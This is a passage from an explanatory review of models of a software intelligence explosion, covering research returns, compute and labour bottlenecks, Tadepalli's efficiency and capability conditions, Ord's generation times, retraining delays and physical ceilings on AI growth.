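Other gains appear only when models grow. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3×10¹⁶. The trend gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold when extended to the 10²³ operations of a large modern model. Most of this gain comes from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

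On this account, developers could record rapid software progress for years by training larger models, without inventing anything. That progress would stop if hardware were held constant, and an estimate of r that attributed it to researchers' work would be far too high. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. Ho also notes that models kept improving in the year before he wrote, although the computing power used to train them hardly grew. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does. Overall, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

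Most estimates of r measure the computing power needed to train AI systems, but the equation depends on the computing power needed to run them, since doubling the AI workforce on fixed hardware requires each system to run on half as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models gains in efficiency and capability separately and finds that the returns to each must exceed 1 to sustain the loop. Its baseline values are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both 95% ranges include 1. A high average return could therefore include an efficiency return that is too low.

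### Experiments instead of old records

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from historical data, because researchers, computing power and data all grew together. They propose experiments that change one of these at a time. One would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much each improves an algorithm. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as the others, constant hardware would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion. If they made much less progress, that would suggest that most of the progress past estimates attributed to researchers came from computing power.

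Another experiment would vary the scale of training to test whether improvements discovered in small models also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can use small models to test many more ideas with the same hardware. A further study would separate the effects of data and algorithms, for example by training old and new designs on both old and new data. The historical record rarely allows this comparison because developers usually changed both together.

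The main difficulty is that a test at the largest scale uses as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it. The experiments would also measure human researchers, or the AI systems available at the time, rather than the much larger workforce of an intelligence explosion. Even so, a randomised budget would provide better evidence of hardware's effect than another author count.

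### Extrapolating the returns themselves

A feedback model predicts a break from the past trend over time, but its value of r comes from another past trend. On a plot of the logarithm of efficiency against the logarithm of cumulative research input, r is the slope of the line. This relationship is much like Wright's law, with research in place of production. The forecaster extends the line and assumes that AI labour will move along it faster than human researchers did.

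At an r of 1.2, a millionfold gain in efficiency takes nearly 17 doublings of cumulative research input, but the computer vision data cover only ten years, in which the number of authors doubled about nine times. Extrapolating this far beyond the data magnifies any error in the slope, as it does in Farmer and Lafond's price forecasts. The vision estimate also uses a single average growth rate, so nobody can check whether the slope was already changing.

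Using the old slope also assumes that AI researchers would affect progress as additional people did, even if their number grew a thousandfold within months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year. Taken literally, Jones's equation implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. On the other hand, AI systems more capable than any human might make discoveries that no number of human researchers could, and the historical slope contains no information about such discoveries.

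## Compute and human work as limits on the loop

Besides researchers, an AI company needs computers to test their ideas, data to train on and, for now, people to do the tasks that AI can't. In the past, those inputs grew along with the number of researchers. If only the number of AI researchers grows, progress may speed up much less than the historical returns suggest.

If a process has ten steps of equal length and nine become instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster, because the last step still takes as long as before. Thorstad, who credits the argument to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, thinks self-improving AI will meet obstacles of this kind, any one of which would be enough to slow the loop. Search methods and neural network designs may already be close to the best achievable. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and nobody can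 make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

The stall is gradual. If AI researchers handle the nine steps and work s times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/s). The first doubling of s makes research 82% faster, but the eighth adds only about 3%. By then, the AI workforce may still be doubling on schedule, but its growth no longer makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

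### How well one input can replace another

The tenfold limit holds if the steps are fixed, but researchers who are short of computers can rearrange the work, for example by thinking longer about which experiments to run. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Taxis and taxi drivers have an elasticity near zero, because a second driver is of little use without a second car.

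A standard formula for research effort F, with computing power K and labour L, is

F = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where a is the weight on computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a L^(1−a). The table holds computing power at 1, gives it a weight of 0.1 and increases labour from a starting level of 1.

| Elasticity, σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
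|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 219 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 501 | no limit |
| 2 | 8.7 | 816 | no limit |

The ten-step process corresponds to the row for an elasticity of 0.5. Any elasticity below 1 limits how much research can speed up, but at 0.8 research could become thousands of times faster before reaching the limit. Giving computing power more weight lowers the limit sharply. With equal weights on computing power and labour, unlimited labour raises effort only 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.8 and twofold at 0.5.

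Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation and held hardware fixed. If σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually substitute for almost everything else, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ equals 1, labour counts in proportion to its weight, and (1−a)λ must exceed β. Ho and Whitfill assumed this case in their correction for constant hardware. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed human workforce could then produce an explosion without AI.

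When σ is 1, the result depends heavily on the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes σ is 1 for technology in general, where thinking has to be combined with physical labour and equipment. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending, so a thousandfold increase in thinking raises research effort about 126-fold. With the weight of one-third that Ho and Whitfill used for AI research, the same increase raises effort only tenfold.

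### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. If the two are easy to swap, companies should have bought far more computing power per employee. The data cover 27 firm-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, compute prices from rental rates for graphics processors, and wages from financial statements where available and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research in this period.

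The first specification treats all research computing power as one input and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when wages double relative to compute prices, companies use six times as much computing power per employee. AI labour could then speed up research substantially without more hardware.

The second specification counts experiments at close to the scale of a company's largest models, which need more computing power as those models grow. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

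The specifications disagree because they imply that the price of compute relative to researchers moved in opposite directions. One uses the price of a unit of computing power, which became much cheaper relative to a researcher. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when they can replace an expensive input with a cheap one. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which became more expensive relative to a researcher because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which is consistent with researchers being a poor substitute for them.

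Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing power, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, which makes the ratio of research to training nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error would leave the estimates of σ unchanged, because the calculation depends on proportional changes, but a ratio that shifted over the years could distort both.

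The assumption that companies need experiments and people in fixed proportions fits the second specification especially poorly. That specification holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so under the assumption staff should have stayed constant too. But headcounts at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024.

If the first specification were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Its estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and one alternative calculation lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below their model's threshold of 1, although not statistically distinguishable from it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

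### Better experiments, or more of them

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that much of today's computing power goes to experiments that a larger or more careful workforce could avoid. More researchers could generate better ideas, reject weak ones by argument and use small trials to plan the large ones. If results from an experiment at one-thousandth of full scale carry over to the largest models, a company can run a thousand informative experiments with the computing power needed for one at full scale.

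This reply is stronger if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, a fixed ability to do this speeds up progress but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. If AI researchers could learn the same lesson from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, and later at a millionth, they could run more useful experiments without any new chips. Nobody knows how small the experiments can be before this stops working, and some improvements seem to show their value only at large scale, as the comparison of the transformer with older networks suggested.

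More efficient algorithms don't automatically relieve the shortage of compute. They reduce the compute needed to train any given model, but developers also use them to train better models on the same computers, so a test at the new frontier can take as large a share of the hardware as before.

Davidson and Houlden accounted for the shortage when they estimated r, but lowered their estimate only from 4 to 3. That reduction is equivalent to giving labour a weight of three-quarters with an elasticity of 1. If they had used Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third and kept their later adjustments, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

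AI systems that do research also need computing power, so on fixed hardware they compete with their own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. The share presumably started very small, but if it kept rising, running more AI programmers would leave less hardware for testing their code.

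### Tasks that people still have to do

Even with unlimited computers, research could slow down because AI can do only part of it. In 2019, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as a further stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another in making goods and finding ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the three emphasised that the remaining tasks could hold back growth, but found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated both kinds of work.

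Karthik Tadepalli adapted this approach to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026. In his model, people can do every research task and AI can do some share of them, α, which he calls its capability. Efficiency, ν, is the amount of work a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI can perform. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

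1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = cA^η.

The number of people and the stock of computers stay fixed. The computers run only AI researchers, so the model doesn't include experiments. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1.

If AI learns to do only 90% of the tasks (α = 0.9) but its efficiency rises without limit, the whole human staff can move to the remaining tenth, giving each of those tasks ten times as many people. At an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, research output can then rise 100-fold, instead of tenfold as in Thorstad's arithmetic. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, it can rise about 370-fold. Output is still capped at that of an all-human staff divided by (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), and the cap rises only if AI learns to do more of the tasks.

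Suppose AI keeps learning new tasks but its efficiency stays the same. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computers to do the work of another 1,000, its output never exceeds that of 2,000 researchers, because the extra capability only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

An explosion therefore requires both kinds of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

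efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/[(1−σ)β] > 1.

The efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human work doubles when cumulative research input doubles. An explosion can occur even if AI never takes over the last task, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough.

### An efficiency return close to the threshold

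Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by that of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86. The efficiency figure combines four studies. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computing power needed for an AI system to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which is closest to what the model requires. Three estimates of efficiency gains in training share the other half equally.

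He measured capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with 50% probability, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. He combined the horizon's growth with the distribution of working time across tasks of different lengths. On his fitted curve, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributed 46% of horizon growth to software and the rest to computing power, which gave capability returns of 3.45. At that value, each doubling of research input raises the ceiling set by human work about 11-fold.

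Changing the inputs in his formulas shows how much room there is for error.

| Assumption changed | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Use only the estimate based on running costs | 1.36 | 3.45 |
| Count experimental compute as a research input | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| Allow no substitution between tasks | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Fit task lengths from one hour upwards instead of four | 1.07 | 1.37 |
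| Make both of the last two changes | 1.07 | 0.53 |

The baseline fit of task lengths relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and no one has measured the elasticity between AI research tasks. The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and ultimately from studies of how capital replaces labour across whole economies. The capability result holds if only one of these figures is badly wrong, but fails if both are badly wrong in the same direction. The efficiency result can fail with one reasonable change in what counts as research input.

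Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, producing an explosion. Only capability improved fast enough in another 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws.

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and there is no evidence that every value in them is equally likely. The data also come from different periods. For example, staff growth is measured mostly since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

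The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four studies' estimates range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and the central estimate happens to lie almost exactly at the threshold.

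The model omits experiments, which probably makes an explosion look too easy. But it also leaves out much of what AI that surpasses the best people could contribute. It treats an AI with much better judgement about which research to pursue only as a more efficient worker on that task, although the AI's choices could redirect all the other tasks. The model also can't describe a world in which AI does every research task, because some human work always remains in it.

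Treating AI technology as a single quantity hides another possible obstacle. Suppose training a model relies on two algorithms that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if that one came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such mismatches to cause growth spurts that fade unless AI also starts improving the other algorithm. They think AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

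Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research productivity rises for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. This approach also avoids specifying how people, AI and experiments combine. They estimate that algorithms must become roughly 15% more efficient to add a point, and that efficiency rises about in proportion to cumulative research effort. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reported productivity gains gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure is rising. Self-reported gains are weak evidence, but the 9% already includes the effects of any bottlenecks the engineers face.

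### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the task approach to the American economy. They call tasks "weak links" because scarcity in any one of them limits total output, however abundant the others become. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

In Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis, automation mattered mainly because it moved tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as they did. This estimate calls for caution because they identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

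A simulation in a preliminary draft from March 2026 models a future in which automation speeds up the search for ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in the second case, growth does not explode until machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output.

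The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that automation will come much sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. He or she forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Both sides accept that weak links hold back growth while they last, but they disagree about how long the weak links will last.

Slow growth across the economy is compatible with a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the software loop only requires AI to get better at finding algorithms. AI could become extremely good at that, and at other work with easily checked answers, while nursing or construction hardly changed. The 2.5% forecast is therefore weak evidence about software, which has far fewer physical tasks to automate.

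### Feedback through chips and budgets

Most of these bottlenecks come from assuming that some input, such as hardware, stays fixed. If hardware can improve too, two feedback loops that are each too weak to produce an intelligence explosion can produce one together.

Suppose software and hardware each have a growth exponent of 0.8 when the other stays constant, so the growth rate of either one alone would gradually fall. Suppose also that doubling one multiplies the speed of progress in the other by 2^0.3. If both double, each improves 2^1.1 times as fast, so the combined growth exponent is 1.1, which is above the threshold.

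Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek analyse networks of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years when AI does all software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This condition is much like the one on capability in Tadepalli's model.

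Within a single company, better models can also bring in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening. This loop doesn't require AI to have much effect on national output, but it does add hardware, whereas a software intelligence explosion is defined by the assumption that hardware stays fixed.

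Automating production has a still more direct effect, because machines that build machines increase the stock of equipment even without new ideas. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of economic models that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth, but automating research might not.

The six-year simulation and Jones and Tonetti's forecast of 2060 both describe explosions and include feedback between automation and research. The shorter forecast starts with software research already fully automated. In the longer one, automation spreads gradually through the feedback loop, and the last human tasks disappear only after decades. This difference in starting point probably explains much of the gap between the two forecasts.

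## The time each round takes and the ceilings on growth

The equations behind these forecasts assume that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, somebody first has to train and test the improved model, or build the improved chip. Toby Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, he argues that continuous equations hide the generation time even though it largely determines whether growth can be singular.

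### Growth in rounds

Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes them well enough. In AI development, a step can last months or years, so a smooth curve may be badly wrong.

To model the steps, let Aₙ be the capability of AI after n rounds and f(Aₙ) the gain from the next round:

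Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

Suppose the gain is the square of the present level, a growth exponent of 2. Starting from 1, with k = 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If each round takes a year, capability has only reached 2 by then. Over the next four years it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and in the sixth year it passes ten trillion. This growth is roughly double-exponential, but capability is finite at every date.

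A faster-growing f still doesn't produce a singularity when each round takes a year. Capability can't become infinite within ten years because each round's gain is finite and there are only ten rounds. The same reasoning applies to any generation time, fixed or varying, that never falls below some minimum. Even a minimum of one second, which would allow more than 31 million rounds a year, would rule out a singularity.

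Ord gives an example of this kind, in which AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is super-exponential but doesn't lead to a singularity. If the pattern continued with one round a month, AI would be 310 times as capable after a year and 81 million times as capable after two.

Doubling times can be misleading. A round that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the gains per round grow fast enough, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though every round still takes a year. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round takes.

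A delay has the same effect in a continuous equation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, added a deployment delay of D months to Jones's model of research. In their version, the AI workforce depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding further ideas depends on current software. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, however high the returns to research (r).

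Growth can still be extremely fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually doubles at regular intervals. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the interval is about 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain after one interval and a trillionfold gain after two. The early stages are much slower than in the model without a delay, which reaches infinity in under 17 months with the same parameters. By that date, the delayed model has grown only about tenfold, based on a numerical solution that assumes a constant level before the start.

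Li and colleagues point out that their proof depends on where the delay enters the equation. It doesn't cover a system in which some improvements also feed back instantly.

### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the duration of round n and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem states that A has a singularity if and only if

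ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ = ∞.

Capability can pass every finite level by a certain date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound over the endless series of rounds. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If capability has a bound, even infinitely many rounds can't exceed it. When both conditions hold, all the rounds are over by a certain date, and capability has passed every finite level by then.

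Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and capability remains finite. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty.

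In the other case, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. These slightly shorter rounds add up to about 100.6 years, while the total gain has no limit, so a singularity occurs in year 101. Capability grows slowly for most of that century. It has risen by about 10 after ten years and by about 100 after 64. A year before the singularity, the total gain is only 461, and it passes 1,000 with less than two days left.

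Ord concludes that singular growth depends more on shortening the rounds than on increasing the gain from each. But the same two cases show that a singularity is a poor measure of danger, because the process without one would overwhelm the world in its third year, while the singular process would leave people decades to prepare.

In Solomonoff's idea of AI researchers speeding up Moore's law, each round takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. Speed doesn't have to double each round for this to hold. If round length shrinks in proportion to speed, the total is still finite when the machines of generation n are n^1.01 times as fast as the first, but infinite when they are only n times as fast.

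### A minimum round time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that in the Moore's law example no round could take less than a month. The first five rounds would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round would take one month. Computing power would then double every month, growing a thousandfold every ten months, instead of reaching infinity after 48 months. If each round added a fixed amount instead of doubling the total, growth would become linear.

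He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

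A model of super-exponential growth would fit only the second phase, but it could still help predict that phase. Growth returns to an exponential in the third phase only if each round keeps improving AI by the same proportion. In the model of Li and colleagues, the proportional gain from each round keeps rising when r is above 1, so growth stays faster than exponential even with a constant delay. A minimum round time rules out a singularity, but whether the growth rate keeps rising depends on the returns to research.

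In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a limit on how fast the feedback itself can grow. He compares how much a small improvement boosts later research with how much harder it makes further progress. If the ratio of the two, R, is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More researchers and computers speed up this growth, but they can't push it past R-fold per cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. Shortening the cycle to three months raises it to about 5.

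A slow loop can still transform AI eventually, so the theorem is weak evidence about how likely an explosion is. Ord is more sceptical than his mathematics requires. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said he thought AI research on AI probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

### Training runs, experiments and factories

The minimum round time depends on which part of AI is being improved. In Ord's examples, a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Better training methods take months, and a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, takes seconds. Fast rounds can't replace slow ones for long. An agent could rewrite its scaffold thousands of times a day, but the model would stay the same, and the gains would probably soon run out.

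Training time is the obvious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. In early 2025, training a leading model from scratch took about three months. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note he describes as rough, Tom Davidson examines whether this would prevent an explosion.

Davidson's answer relies on using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same three months or an equally capable one in half the time. He estimated that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20%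 longer. The effect is larger if the explosion would otherwise be very abrupt. For example, if one doubling of efficiency would have been enough to double the pace, two are now needed.

A simple simulation gave much longer delays. It starts when AI takes over all AI research, with efficiency doubling roughly every month, and splits computing power equally between research and continual retraining. The table shows how many months software takes to become infinite in the model.

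| Doublings of efficiency that double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion last 2 to 3.5 times as long here, rather than 1.2 times as long. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of training runs when progress speeds up. They are still long if automation arrives suddenly, but companies have time to shorten them beforehand if it arrives gradually. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are much shorter by then or a lot of progress comes from methods that need no retraining.

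None of these results includes a minimum training time. Ten halvings would cut a 100-day run to less than two and a half hours, and the model allows the halvings to continue forever. Davidson acknowledges that such short runs require splitting the work across enough chips at once, and that retraining could slow the explosion much more if that proved impossible. If every improvement had to wait for a training run, then by Ord's theorem any minimum would remove the infinity from the table. So the analysis supports only the conclusion that retraining need not stop progress from accelerating while runs can still get shorter.

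Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, take effect without training a new model from scratch. Davidson left them out of his retraining model and thinks they might allow a very fast explosion. How much they matter depends on how far they can improve a fixed model, which also limits Ord's fast loops.

Hardware is harder to speed up. Better software might design a chip in an afternoon, but somebody still has to equip a factory to make it. Experiments fall in between. Small ones can finish in minutes, but one that takes a month to train a model needs more or faster chips to finish sooner.

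### Where growth could stop

Capability could also reach a ceiling. Thorstad points to the physical constraints that are slowing Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy, and a circuit can carry only so much before it overheats. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Some transistors are only about ten atoms wide, so they are hard to make, and quantum effects begin to interfere with them. Thorstad expects every route to better AI to meet such constraints eventually. Engineers may find ways around some of them, but growth will probably slow while they look.

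This is a good argument against extending a hardware trend indefinitely. It applies less directly to a software intelligence explosion, which uses existing chips. It also includes no estimate of how far away the constraints are. A limit one order of magnitude above present AI would have very different consequences from a limit ten orders above.

Some limits follow from physics. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) converts limits on power, memory and bandwidth into limits on the speed of improvement. One limit it uses is Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. It equals Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature times ln 2, or about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A data centre with a gigawatt of power could therefore erase at most about 3.5×10²⁹ bits a second.

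If a limit such as Landauer's caps the rate at which capability rises, capability can grow at most linearly, and there is no singularity. But Landauer's limit applies to erased bits. Deriving a limit on AI progress from it also requires knowing how much each bit of computation can improve capability, and better algorithms could increase that amount.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agrees that physics probably prevents a literal singularity. But he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to a singularity. He distinguishes an inward explosion, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, from an outward one, which turns more matter into computers. The inward explosion ends when the matter computes as efficiently as physics allows, and the outward one ends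 when the accessible matter runs out. Outward growth slows long before then. Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be at best cubic, because the speed of light limits how fast the radius of the occupied region can grow.

Growth could hit several lower ceilings first. Ord suggests that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same hardware. Training data could also run out in particular fields, especially where knowledge is hard to put into words. An explosion could therefore stop with AI that is superb at some tasks and mediocre at others. Different explosions could also stop at different ceilings, so the resulting machines may not be equally intelligent.

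Intelligence itself may have an upper limit. Hutter's simplest example is a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. A perfect strategy is easy to learn, and thinking faster can't improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer can calculate it by searching every line of play to the end. Programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

For the real world, Hutter uses a formal measure of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The measure runs from zero to one, so intelligence cannot grow to infinity on this scale. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement, has the highest score. Rescaling intelligence, I, as 1/(1−I) would give values that go to infinity as I approaches 1, but Hutter doubts that this would correspond to a real explosion.

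Whether intelligence has a maximum matters less than how far that maximum is above human intelligence. If people were already near it, machines with enormous computing power would be faster than we are but not incomprehensibly more intelligent. Hutter doubts that we are near it, though he can't rule it out. He sees no good reason why human intelligence should be close even to the biological maximum, since people are more intelligent than dogs and dogs are more intelligent than worms. That extrapolation is plausible, but it doesn't estimate how much further intelligence could increase.

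Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress could keep accelerating even after capabilities reached a ceiling. In the tic-tac-toe world, researchers could keep reducing the computing power a perfect player needs, but its play could not improve.

### Large gains below the ceiling

A model can be accurate for a long stretch and still fail near a ceiling. For example, the equation with a growth exponent of 2 that reaches infinity after one year can be given a ceiling at a million times the starting level by multiplying its right-hand side by 1 − A/1,000,000. The curves with and without the ceiling differ by less than 1% during the first thousandfold gain. The curve with the ceiling reaches half a million times the starting level about six minutes after the original curve reaches infinity. An exponential with the same initial growth rate would have risen less than threefold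 by then.

The ceiling therefore rules out the equation's prediction of infinite growth, but the equation could still be right about the first thousandfold gain. Ord makes the same point about ordinary exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though the process later levels off. The feedback model is useful only if the ceiling is far enough above the starting point and growth doesn't slow too much on the way. In their simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assumed 6 to 16 orders of magnitude between the starting point and the ceiling.

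Feedback can weaken well before AI reaches the ceiling. In one of Burtsev's examples, progress gets harder as the remaining room for improvement shrinks. If the boost from each improvement stays the same and R starts at 2, R falls to 1 when half the room is left. AI keeps improving after that, but each improvement leads to less further improvement than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Any ceiling or minimum round time rules this out if every improvement has to go through the loop. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a growth rate that rises with the level of AI while outside inputs stay constant. That could still happen for a while despite these limits, and it may last long enough for enormous gains.

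Progress can be dangerous without continually accelerating. Ord considers a case in which automated research makes everything happen ten times as fast. If capability would have been A(t) with human researchers, it becomes A(10t), so each year brings a decade's worth of progress. An exponential curve stays exponential and has no singularity, but regulators and safety researchers who still work at human speed have about five weeks to respond to what would have been a year of developments. A company six months behind the leader would trail it by five years of progress at the old pace.

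## Long-run growth and technology trends as evidence for an explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion often argue that it would continue a long-run pattern in which population, economic output and technology have all grown faster and faster. According to a 1960 equation based on that pattern, the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has already passed.

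### The doomsday equation

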